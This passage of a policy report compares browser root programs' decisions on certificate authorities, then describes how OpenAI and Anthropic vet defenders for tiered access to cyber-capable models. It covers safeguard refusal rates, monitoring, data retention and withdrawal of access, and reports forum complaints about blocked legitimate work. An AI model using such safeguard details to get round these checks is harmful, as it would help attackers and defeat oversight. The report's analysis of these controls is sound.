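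Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and is meant to ensure that Mozilla, auditors and the public can understand how a CA's systems work. Under a draft of the CCADB's policy, described in *Further Improving the CCADB Policy and Incident Reporting Guidelines*, auditors should check a CA's public incident reports against the evidence from their audit. This would give readers some assurance that a CA's account of its own failure is true, although the draft only recommends the check and does not require it.

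Mozilla's published reasoning and the CCADB's six-week discussions affect the vendors more directly. When Mozilla explains in public why it has accepted or dropped a CA, a vendor that decides differently can expect questions. But neither binds Google, which can still keep a CA out of Chrome's store even if Mozilla and every commenter support it.

The prospect of breaking websites probably restrains the vendors more than any of this. About 4.5 million of the affected Microsoft certificates were in active use when the incident began. If Google had suddenly rejected them all, Chrome's users would have lost access to a large part of Microsoft's cloud and might well have blamed Chrome. Firmaprofesional had only 948 unexpired website certificates under the hierarchy that Google chose to phase out. A refused applicant has none that Chrome trusts, so turning it away breaks no websites. The risk of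 user complaints therefore protects the biggest CAs but not newcomers, who also have the least right to an explanation.

### How the vendors consult on new rules

The criticism that root programs are opaque is weakest for rule-making. Google sent a draft of version 1.8 of its policy to the CAs in its store on 20 October 2025 and gave them a month to respond. More than 20 CAs sent roughly 80 questions. Google answered every question and changed the draft in response to some. It sent out a second draft on 17 December, made one more minor change, and published the policy on 5 February 2026.

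The CAs then had 22 days to read the final version and formally acknowledge it. They asked only two questions, both to confirm that they had understood the text, which suggests the consultation had already cleared up most of the confusion.

However, Google consulted its existing members but not the public or the CAs still applying to join, even though version 1.8 includes rules that apply only to applicants. Google also prefers to take questions by email. It has cut back its routine presentations at Forum meetings, saying it wants to leave more time for CAs to present security improvements, and it prepared no slides for the March 2026 meeting. Answers by email may be more careful, but other CAs and the public don't see them.

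Microsoft opened its draft to a wider audience by posting the proposed changes on GitHub, where anyone could read them. It invited comments from 10 March to 1 April 2026, with a final text due on 15 April. But it listed the rule on public incident reports as taking effect on 1 April, the last day for comments and two weeks before the final text was due. CAs commenting on that rule could reasonably have wondered whether Microsoft was still open to changing it.

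Apple surveyed the CAs in its program about its own draft. It first gave them until the Monday after the March meeting to reply, then extended the deadline to Friday 20 March after Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon Trust Services, Amazon's CA, asked for more time. Apple was less flexible on substance. When a participant argued that separate policy documents for roots and intermediates could give clearer explanations, Hollenback acknowledged the point but said Apple wanted one consistent format it could review efficiently.

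Mozilla discusses its drafts on a public mailing list. In *MRSP 3.1*, Wilson (2026) posted proposed wording on how CAs should publish their policy documents and asked for feedback. Wayne, the commenter from the Microsoft threads, compared the old and new versions and found the new one no worse.

Objections can change a rule quickly when the vendors agree with them. A draft CCADB policy would have required audit reports to describe how auditors chose their samples, starting with audits in 2027. At the March meeting, Tim Crawford of BDO, an accounting firm, warned that CAs' systems vary too much for auditors to comply with the draft as written. Chris Clements of Chrome suggested leaving the requirement out of the coming update until they could define it better, and Hollenback agreed.

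Other requests achieved less. Roman Fischer of SwissSign asked the programs to coordinate their requirements for policy documents, because CAs were finding it harder to satisfy several different sets of rules. Hollenback replied that the programs try to avoid outright conflicts but have their own goals.

The vendors are also more willing to set deadlines for CAs than for themselves. Apple wants to approve any third-party CA that its members sign for, but has declined to set itself a time limit, so a CA would be unable to tell a business partner when to expect an answer. Mozilla's mailing list *dev security policy* records a three-week public discussion of a similar question, whether JPRS could operate a CA under SECOM's root. The discussion did not guarantee approval, but SECOM knew how long the public would have to object.

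## Does private discretion make the programs faster or safer?

Past removals give little support to the argument that vendors need sole discretion because having to justify themselves to outsiders would make them act too late to protect users from a bad CA. Mozilla explains most of its removals, yet it has usually acted about as early as Apple and often well before Microsoft. Other arguments for discretion are stronger, but most of them support letting one organisation use its judgement much more than they support keeping its reasons private.

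### One decision-maker, undisclosed reasons and no appeal

Sole discretion lets a vendor decide alone, keep its reasons private and refuse appeals. A vendor could have any one of these powers without the others, and not all of them save time.

A vendor that decides alone saves the time it would take to reach agreement with others. Keeping its reasons private saves the time needed to write them down and the time a CA would need to answer questions in public. Refusing appeals saves time only if an appeal would put the decision on hold, and it need not, since a vendor could block a CA immediately and hear its appeal later.

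Mozilla is a useful comparison because it decides alone but does much of its reasoning in public. It is as free to stay silent as Google, and its *Root Inclusion Considerations* repeats a policy clause that it is "under no obligation to explain the reasoning behind any inclusion decision". But it questions CAs on a public mailing list and usually says why it is removing them. If silence made a program faster, Apple and Microsoft should regularly act faster than Mozilla. The comparison cannot test the effect of appeals, because none of the four programs is known to offer an appeal to an independent body.

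Private rule-making also need not be secret. Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller (2023), in *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet*, studied the CA/Browser Forum as a private body that provides a public benefit. They interviewed ten practitioners, mostly very active ones, and used the Forum's published minutes for January 2013 to July 2022 to compile the names, employers and attendance of 564 participants. Outsiders have no comparable record of how Apple or Microsoft decides which CAs to admit.

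### Removal dates compared with Mozilla's

The best evidence on speed comes from *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021), which collected 619 snapshots of ten root stores from 2000 to 2021. It identified the six CAs that Mozilla had removed since 2010 over urgent security concerns, then looked for when each of the other stores stopped trusting the same roots. Apple and Microsoft had never trusted one of the six, Procert, for websites, which leaves five to compare.

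| CA | Mozilla removed its roots | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 6 October 2011 | 6 days later | 37 days earlier |
| CNNIC | 27 July 2017 | 758 days earlier | 944 days later |
| WoSign | 14 November 2017 | Never had its roots | 53 days earlier |
| StartCom | 14 November 2017 | One of three roots still trusted after 1,175 days | 53 days earlier |
| Certinomis | 5 July 2019 | In the store for about 18 months more; blocked separately at an unknown date | Still trusted after 607 days |

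The table records when a root left the store, but a program can protect users before then, so the dates can make Mozilla look slower than it was in several of these cases. DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose keys attackers used in 2011 to forge certificates for well-known websites. Mozilla sent out a protective update on 29 August, about a day before Microsoft stopped trusting DigiNotar, and Apple followed on 9 September. The table's later dates for Mozilla and Apple are when they next published their root lists.

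CNNIC, a Chinese CA, issued an intermediate certificate that another company used to forge website certificates. Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates from 1 April 2015, through code outside its root list. Apple removed the roots about three months later but continued to accept 1,429 existing certificates. Microsoft immediately revoked the intermediate but trusted CNNIC's roots until February 2020, almost five years after Mozilla's cut-off.

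Mozilla also acted against WoSign and StartCom before Microsoft did, despite Microsoft's apparent lead. Mozilla began rejecting their new certificates in late 2016, nearly a year before Microsoft took a similar step. Apple blocked WoSign at least as early as Mozilla did. It also rejected new StartCom certificates, so the root that stayed in its store may have done less harm than the table suggests.

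Apple therefore acted about as quickly as Mozilla in the cases where the dates are known, while Microsoft was much slower in every case after DigiNotar. Both companies disclosed less than Mozilla, so secrecy doesn't explain why Microsoft was slower than Apple.

The study's design favors Mozilla because Ma and colleagues started from Mozilla's removals, so they could not find a CA that Apple or Microsoft dropped and Mozilla kept. Such cases may exist. For example, it is unclear whether Mozilla ever followed Apple in restricting Netlock. The dates are also approximate, and Ma and colleagues recommend comparing them only in months or years. They excluded Chrome's own store because Google was still introducing it in May 2021.

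Their data on software that copies Mozilla's list suggest that slow updates also cause delay. Mozilla's decision on Certinomis and its reasons were public, but Debian and Ubuntu still took 332 days to remove the root, Android 430 and Amazon Linux 630. Amazon Linux was on average nearly five significant versions behind Mozilla's list. A decision doesn't protect users until it reaches their software, so Chrome's ability to update its list within a day probably matters more to its users than Google's right to withhold reasons.

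### What slows a withdrawal

The TrustCor case is a more direct test because all the programs could read the same accusations in November 2022. When Mozilla questioned the company, it said that if the answers were not good enough by 22 November, it would reject TrustCor certificates issued after 29 November while the discussion continued.

Microsoft's *November 2022 Deployment Notice* (2022), dated 29 November, lists three TrustCor roots that Microsoft was restricting and gives no reasons. Microsoft acted one day before Mozilla's final decision, without a public inquiry of its own. Google announced its decision on 15 December, about two weeks after the other two.

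Microsoft's reported cut-off of 1 November covered about four more weeks of certificates than Mozilla's, but a program that explains its decisions can also choose a date in the past. A separate risk of public questioning is that it could warn a dishonest CA, which might then issue certificates while it still can. Mozilla dealt with this by threatening to remove TrustCor's roots early if the company backdated certificates or misused them.

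Microsoft may also have acted quickly partly because Mozilla questioned TrustCor in public. Microsoft's staff could read TrustCor's answers, and outsiders' objections to them, without asking any questions themselves. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* describes a database of 1,690 incidents that CAs reported in Bugzilla between 2014 and 2025. Microsoft's root program made no recorded comment on CA governance in any of them. It may question CAs privately, but if it relies on the public threads, its speed depends on other programs questioning CAs in public.

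Unlike the older studies, the same database covers the period since Chrome launched its own store. Among 16 cases in which CAs lost trust, the median time from the CA's first recorded incident to its distrust was 3.2 years. An extra month for a public explanation would have added less than 3% to that. Not all of the 3.2 years was delay, since most CAs have incidents and few deserve removal for their first. But 10 of the 16 cases involved a documented pattern of earlier incidents, so the programs often had the evidence long before they acted.

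A shortage of staff time may be part of the reason. In 2017 Mozilla took part in 79% of the compliance discussions in Bugzilla. By 2025 its share was 8% and Chrome's was 18%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled. The right to act without explanation won't make a root program act sooner if nobody there is reading a CA's reports.

The fear of breaking websites also slows root programs down. According to Closure's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025), distrust has historically taken longer and been more complicated for larger CAs. In 2020, a few days after Mozilla began to phase out 12 roots belonging to Symantec, once the largest CA, Debian removed 11 of them outright because its root list could not express a phase-out. Users complained so much that Debian put them back.

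Engineers disagree about how far technology can ease this problem. *Trust Anchor Identifiers*, a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, argues that a browser with stricter requirements has to choose between its users' security and a burden on everyone else. It proposes that browsers tell websites which roots they accept, so that each site can send a certificate that works. A rival IETF draft, *Trust is non-negotiable* (2024), replies that websites have long used cross-signed certificates to adopt new roots. The dispute is about compatibility, and a vendor would face the same problem whether or not it published its reasons.

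### Whether the less open programs keep safer stores

Ma and colleagues used simple measures of how well each vendor maintained its store. One was how soon it removed roots that used MD5, an obsolete signing method, or 1024-bit RSA keys, which are too short to be safe. Apple and Mozilla had finished by September 2016, but Microsoft took until March 2018.

They also found an average of 9.9 expired roots in each snapshot of Microsoft's store, compared with 2.9 in Apple's and 1.2 in Mozilla's. Microsoft's store was larger, but expired roots still made up about 4% of it, against 2% of Apple's and 1% of Mozilla's. Microsoft may have kept some expired roots to check old signed software. Apple's results are close to Mozilla's even though Apple disclosed the least, so a vendor can evidently maintain a store well without explaining its decisions.

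The stores differ more in whom they admit. Ma and colleagues found 30 roots that only Microsoft trusted for websites. By their count, 11 of these had already failed to get into Mozilla's store, because Mozilla refused them or the CA gave up after critical review. Mozilla had rejected a South Korean government root because it had confidential subordinate CAs with no technical limits, and a Tunisian one after public discussion exposed repeated errors in issuing certificates. Microsoft may have known about these problems and judged them acceptable, or it may have missed them.

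Purushothaman and colleagues later compared five stores, the three main ones plus Android's and Ubuntu's. They counted 61 government roots in Microsoft's store, 49 of which appeared in none of the others. Microsoft has a reason to accept government roots, since many governments use Windows for their own services. Its rules limit some governments to certificates for their own domains, but the researchers could not tell whether Windows enforced this limit or whether it existed only in the contracts.

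Fina, a Croatian CA, shows how much a little-used root can matter. In 2021 only Microsoft trusted its root, and its application to Mozilla was still pending. In September 2025 an outside researcher discovered that Fina had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for looking up domain names. Edge and other Windows software trusted the certificates, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Unmitigated Risk counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina intermediate involved, and argued that such a CA clearly failed Microsoft's requirement of "broad value to Windows customers and the internet community".

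Mozilla's slow public process had kept Fina out, so in this case delay protected users. One case doesn't prove that open review is safer, and Apple's less open program had not admitted Fina either. But the case undermines the idea that a vendor's private judgement is enough to keep out CAs that bring users more risk than value.

Counts of roots are hard to compare because researchers measure different things at different times. Microsoft's store had 325 roots in a 2019 list, 432 in the comparison published in 2022 and 346 in Unmitigated Risk's database. Some of the change may be real, and some may reflect whether the count included roots for email and software. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), a survey of a decade of such research, found discrepancies and even contradictions among earlier studies.

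### The case for discretion

Some CAs look for ways around fixed rules. WoSign backdated certificates to evade a deadline for giving up SHA-1, another obsolete signing method. After browsers had distrusted StartCom, the French CA Certinomis cross-signed a StartCom root, which made StartCom's certificates work again. Certinomis didn't disclose this for 111 days. If a program could punish only the offences on a published list, it would have to write a new rule each time a CA found a way around the existing ones.

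This is a good reason to let a vendor use its judgement, but the vendor can still publish its grounds for refusal. Mozilla publishes a long list, which includes lying about a problem and a reasonable suspicion of close ties to a company that distributes spyware. It says it may also refuse a CA for reasons not on the list. CAs can therefore see what Mozilla cares about, but avoiding everything on the list doesn't entitle them to be accepted.

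Confidential evidence is harder to deal with. A researcher may report a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or a CA may hand over details of its defences that would help an attacker. More of this material is coming, because Mozilla will require CAs with website roots to obtain a Detailed Controls Report for audit periods that start from July 2027. The report, which Apple has also proposed, lists any weaknesses the auditor found. Mozilla says it is for the CA's managers, the auditors and Mozilla itself, so the public probably won't see it.

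Even then, a vendor can usually name the kind of failure without publishing the proof. It could say that a CA's auditor found inadequate protection of its keys and omit the details. Confidential evidence also seems to have played little part in the known removals. Unmitigated Risk writes that the failures "were in Bugzilla the whole time". That may be an exaggeration, because a database built from Bugzilla will mostly contain cases with public evidence.

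Vendors might also fear being sued over what they publish. DigiCert's lawyers wrote to its competitor Sectigo about comments that Sectigo's compliance chief, Tim Callan, had posted in Bugzilla. Sectigo's general counsel, Brian Holland, quotes the letter's demand that Sectigo make sure Callan's statements "do not continue" in a Bugzilla entry, *DigiCert*. Holland is hardly neutral, but the letter is attached to the entry, so readers can check it.

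The letter was aimed at a rival CA, and no CA is known to have sued a root program over its published reasons. Statements that rely on a CA's own reports are legally safer than general accusations, so legal caution may favour more detail and less loaded wording. A small organisation without Google's lawyers could reasonably worry more about being sued.

A public process also gives CAs a chance to make their competitors look bad. In *Proposal to Close Delayed Revocation Incidents* (2025), a thread on Mozilla's mailing list, a participant objected to keeping entries open "just to make a CA look bad for Sectigo". CAs do have a commercial interest in each other's failures, but it also gives them a reason to look for failures, and anyone can check their claims against the record. In a private process, a competitor could still complain to a vendor, but the accused CA might never see the complaint.

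The argument from urgency is strongest when someone has stolen a key or can guess it. Every hour of delay then exposes users to impersonation, and waiting six weeks for comments would be absurd. In the eMudhra case, however, Google blocked the weak intermediates immediately and still published an explanation. An emergency justifies acting first and explaining afterwards. For slower cases, a provisional cut-off like the one Mozilla set for TrustCor is a workable compromise.

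### The case against discretion

Vendors make mistakes, and openness helps outsiders find them. Ma and colleagues found that Mozilla's published list of removed roots omitted 92 removals and included two that were incomplete, and they told Mozilla. These were mostly clerical errors about roots that had expired or whose owners had requested removal, but nobody outside Mozilla could have found them without its detailed history. When Apple's store changed by 67 roots in one 2014 snapshot, after nearly a year and a half with little change, the researchers could only guess whether Apple had delayed its updates or failed to publish them.

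A vendor can set a high standard of proof for admission and still correct a factual error when a CA points it out. A defender of discretion could argue that vendors should refuse when in doubt, because one mistaken admission exposes everyone, whereas a mistaken refusal does little harm to users, since other CAs sell almost the same product. That is a reason for the high standard, but it doesn't make rechecking the evidence more dangerous.

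Other applicants also learn nothing from secret refusals. In *Incident Reporting in Bugzilla* (Wilson, 2025), Mozilla's program manager hoped that CAs would learn from public discussions of failures. There is some evidence that they do. On Sectigo's *Did the Bugzilla Bloodbath Change Anything?*, a podcast about recent CA removals, the presenters thought the rules were now much clearer and that well-run CAs might feel more comfortable as a result. The presenters work for a CA that survived, so they have reason to be pleased, but they also know the rules from having to follow them.

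Applicants have no such record to learn from. Most of the inclusion requests Google receives have faults, and fewer might if applicants could see examples of refused requests. The best argument against publishing refusals is that a refused CA may prefer privacy. A published refusal could frighten its customers and influence the other vendors, and an applicant that has harmed nobody may not deserve that. Vendors could publish their reasons without naming the CA, although people might guess its identity in such a small industry.

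Unequal treatment is easier to demonstrate in Apple's related program for deciding which public certificate logs its devices trust. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) compared the roots accepted by 54 logs on 27 December 2018 with those accepted by 57 logs on 8 October 2019. Apple required each log to accept every root in Apple's store, which then had 178. None of the Google or DigiCert logs that Apple trusted met this requirement. Most came close, but one Google log that Apple classed as usable accepted only about two of the 178.

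Apple may have had a sensible reason to tolerate this, such as a special purpose for that log. The researchers could detect the gap because the logs published the roots they accepted and Apple published its store. But outsiders usually cannot see the whole file for an inclusion request or the vendor's assessment of it, so they could not tell if Apple had waived a requirement for one CA and enforced it against another.

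Penalties for CAs already in the stores raise the same concern. A former CA engineer, writing in *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, had never seen a root program impose any measure for late revocation. Let's Encrypt, for example, faced none when it failed to revoke certificates on time, and that failure led to a useful new way for CAs to tell websites when to renew their certificates. Leniency was arguably right in that case. But if a program ignores one kind of breach for years and then counts it towards a removal, CAs can't tell how serious it is. The engineer suggests smaller penalties first, such as making a CA issue certificates with shorter lives. A published scale of penalties would make decisions more predictable and still let the vendor choose which penalty to apply.

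Favouritism is the hardest charge to investigate. Ma and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that business relationships between CAs and root programs, especially those involving governments, have influenced admissions. They name no case and could not measure the effect. The vendors need each other's trust, which probably deters blatant favours. But it would do little to stop a vendor from being slower or stricter with a newcomer that competes with its own CA, and outsiders would see only a pending request.

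### Refusals that nobody can check

No study shows how many refusals were mistaken. Apple and Microsoft don't publish the requests they turn down, so researchers can't even calculate a refusal rate. Google's estimate of faulty requests comes closest, but it counts requests that needed more work, and some of those CAs may have joined the program later.

Even a complete list of refusals would not show which ones were mistakes, because nobody can observe how a refused CA would have behaved if browsers had trusted it. A removed CA was trusted for a time, so people can at least argue about its record.

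The closest thing to an experiment is a CA that one program refuses and another admits. Researchers could follow the roots that Mozilla refused and Microsoft trusted, and count how many later caused trouble. A low number might mean that Mozilla had been too strict. But even a single case can be hard to interpret. Mozilla refused a root from the Austrian company e-commerce monitoring because its certificates broke technical rules. By 2021 Mozilla had approved a newer root from the same company, which could suggest that the original refusal was too harsh. But in 2024 Apple restricted the company's certificates without saying what had gone wrong, which could suggest that the refusal was an early warning.

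This method also misses the CAs that matter most to the question, those that every program refuses. Such a CA issues no publicly trusted certificates, files no incident reports and may soon leave the business, so there is no later evidence to show whether the vendors were wrong to refuse it.

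## How do AI developers choose which defenders get early access?

OpenAI and Anthropic sort security defenders into tiers and keep their strongest cyber capabilities for organisations whose identity and work they have checked. Both publish who may apply and at least part of what they look for. Like the root programs, both claim "sole discretion" to withdraw access. Neither promises to tell a refused applicant why, or to let anyone outside the company review the decision.

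### Why the developers restrict access

To fix a flaw in a program, a defender has to find it and often prove that an attacker could use it. An attacker has to do the same work, so a request for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can read the same whether it comes from a hospital's security testers or from criminals who plan to extort the hospital. A developer that doesn't want to help the criminals has to block both or find out who is asking. Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cyber work for this reason, and security professionals who qualify face fewer blocks.

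The choice matters a great deal because the models can now find and exploit serious software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier model. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities as Critical, the top level on the company's risk scale.

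OpenAI screens requests with safeguards separate from the model, and also trains the model to refuse some tasks. It can relax the screening for approved users, but a model may still refuse, so OpenAI also trains special cyber models that refuse less often.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI compared its access tiers by giving its models requests about advanced attacks, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% for users in the lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the higher tier, completed 95.0%. The lower tier helps with work such as analysing malware, but applicants who need help with requests like these need the higher tier.

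### From invitations to tiers

Anthropic began by inviting organisations. Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The named partners included the three root-store vendors, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic did not name the other organisations or say how it had chosen them from the many companies that fit the description.

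In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and required each to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). That brought the total to roughly 200. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the number of participants on its current application pages.

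Defenders outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which also started in April. It offered one level of access, only to the Claude Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic split the CVP into three tiers, made Mythos models available in all of them, and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest tier. These members did not have to reapply or seek new approval for current models, but newcomers to that tier face an in-depth review.

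OpenAI took applications from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has a lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and a higher tier, Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

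| Access | Who may get it | Main uses | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses, governments | Checking flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents | None published | None published |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security tests and research into flaws | None published | None published |
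| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | Finding flaws and proving that they are exploitable | None published | None published |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
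| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Defenders that use these models through a cloud company must still pass the developer's vetting. Anthropic must approve customers that use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI must approve those that use Daybreak through Amazon's.

### What OpenAI asks for

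An individual needs a paid ChatGPT plan, a successful identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device that confirms a login. The key helps stop a thief from taking over an approved account and using its extra capabilities. OpenAI first told existing users to have a key by 1 September 2026, then moved the deadline to 1 October.

A business applies through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it plans to do. An outside company, Persona, may then carry out a "Know Your Business" check. After that, OpenAI makes its own "internal eligibility and suitability checks", as it explains in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, but it doesn't describe what they involve. A business that wants Daybreak Red has to ask its OpenAI account representative, and buying OpenAI's services does not guarantee access.

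OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use. It also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion about as open-ended as Google's test of a CA's value. A large security vendor can easily argue that it meets this criterion, but a two-person firm that protects a few local clinics may find that harder.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI says that some may have it as an exception, but doesn't say how they got it.

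OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* puts considerable risk on the customer. False information on the application form is a material breach, and so is failing to report a change. If someone misuses the customer's access and a third party suffers a loss, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. A bank can probably accept these terms more easily than a small testing firm.

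### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic is much more specific. Its guide to the *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence for each tier, and the company prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to certain security controls. From 15 December 2026, these include phishing-resistant login.

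Red Team Access is for people who look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. An established testing firm can qualify by showing one of several credentials in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these credentials must have a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security program and that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

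Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, but applicants can at least see which ones they don't meet. For example, two excellent testers who founded a company six months ago would not qualify by the small-firm route, though a recent CVE credit in the firm's name might qualify them by another.

Independent researchers are more restricted because they can apply only for Defense Access. If a freelance researcher suspects a flaw in a hospital's booking software, Claude can help confirm it under Defense Access. But Anthropic puts exploit development in the Red Team tier, so the researcher would have to join or form an organisation to get help with that.

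Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems, plus independent research under bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval for each service. Only the firm may use the model, and it must deliver only finished work that its staff have reviewed. OpenAI runs a separate program for security vendors and says in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that model access stays with the approved partner. A small organisation without its own access can therefore still benefit if it can afford to hire a vetted firm.

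### Monitoring and withdrawal

Anthropic requires CVP members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the default is 30 days, according to its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and, by default, people may review the flags. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data on cloud systems they control. This would help a bank or hospital that cannot hand its security work to an outside company.

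OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls but gives fewer details about how it works. Joining Daybreak doesn't change a customer's data-retention settings, but customers whose data OpenAI does not retain generally must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. That model also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

OpenAI and Anthropic can each restrict or end access at their sole discretion, and neither commits to a notice period. OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "if we see activity that violates our policies". Anthropic's wording is narrower because it refers to a violation, but Anthropic decides whether one has occurred.

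Members can also lose access without doing anything malicious. An individual who removes the last qualifying security key from an OpenAI account can lose access to Daybreak, and fixing the problem does not restore it. The user has to verify again and reapply, and may be rejected. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its tier's limit on users, all of its workspaces lose CVP access until it is back within the limit.

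### What a refused applicant can find out

In August 2026, OpenAI told applicants that its verification "does not support retries or appeals". As of November, some applicants may see an option to try again, but OpenAI still says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. It also says Daybreak isn't available in every region, but its help page doesn't list the regions.

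Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days and suggests including stronger evidence. Applicants for the upper tiers who qualify for a lower tier get that lower tier during the rest of the review. But Anthropic doesn't promise to say which part of an application fell short, and it describes no way to appeal a tier decision.

Anthropic does offer help with some related problems. Someone who repeatedly fails the identity check can contact the company through a form, and someone whose whole account it has banned can appeal, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. Members can also use a form in the approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), to report legitimate work that the safeguards still block.

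In October 2026, Anthropic gave a fuller account of why it might refuse an applicant, listing five factors: the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can verify the organisation, the organisation's environment, whom the work ultimately serves, and the tier. The environment includes local law and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to share them. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The list would have helped a refused applicant guess at the reason, but the early December version of the page no longer includes it.

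In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. It did not propose that such a body choose participants or hear appeals.

### Complaints from defenders

Most of the documented complaints are posts on OpenAI's user forum. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reports losing Daybreak Blue after more than a month because of what OpenAI confirmed was a technical problem. OpenAI asked the user to verify again, and the new check found the user ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the old result or change the new one. Another user in the thread lost access on 19 August. A third user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, had access for one day.

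OpenAI apologised on its help page that month, writing that "this was our error". It said it had corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It invited those users to reapply under its current rules but did not promise to restore their access.

The apology does not make clear whether the faulty process had approved people it should have refused. If it had, some of the later refusals may have been correct. The users had no way to tell, because OpenAI does not explain its results.

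Other refusals look more like software faults than judgements about the applicant. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, reported that the identity check kept failing and starting over. Someone else in the thread had trouble on Windows and Android but then registered easily on an iPhone or iPad. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company passed Persona's check but still got messages from OpenAI's system that verification had failed or that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had accepted the same researcher into the CVP at once.

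These posts don't show how common the problem is. People rarely post about applications that went smoothly, nobody has checked the posters' credentials, and neither company publishes how many applicants it refuses. Still, several users independently reported that support staff could not help them, which matches OpenAI's written policy. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user was working with Claude through the CVP while waiting for a fix, and another expected to switch.

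Anthropic's program has also drawn complaints, mainly about its safeguards and the original invitations. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a red-team worker describes running into new blocks in April and objects that Mythos was available only to organisations "hand-selected by Anthropic". The CVP's October expansion partly answers the objection about invitations, because an individual with Defense Access can now use a Mythos model. Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a researcher's work one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon.

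A broader criticism is that the developers' choices affect competition among security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of advantage, so the developers now help decide which companies have an advantage. A security vendor waiting for approval could lose customers to an approved rival, even if its staff are just as skilled. Approval became more valuable in June, when OpenAI opened a program that lets approved vendors use its cyber models in the products and services they sell.

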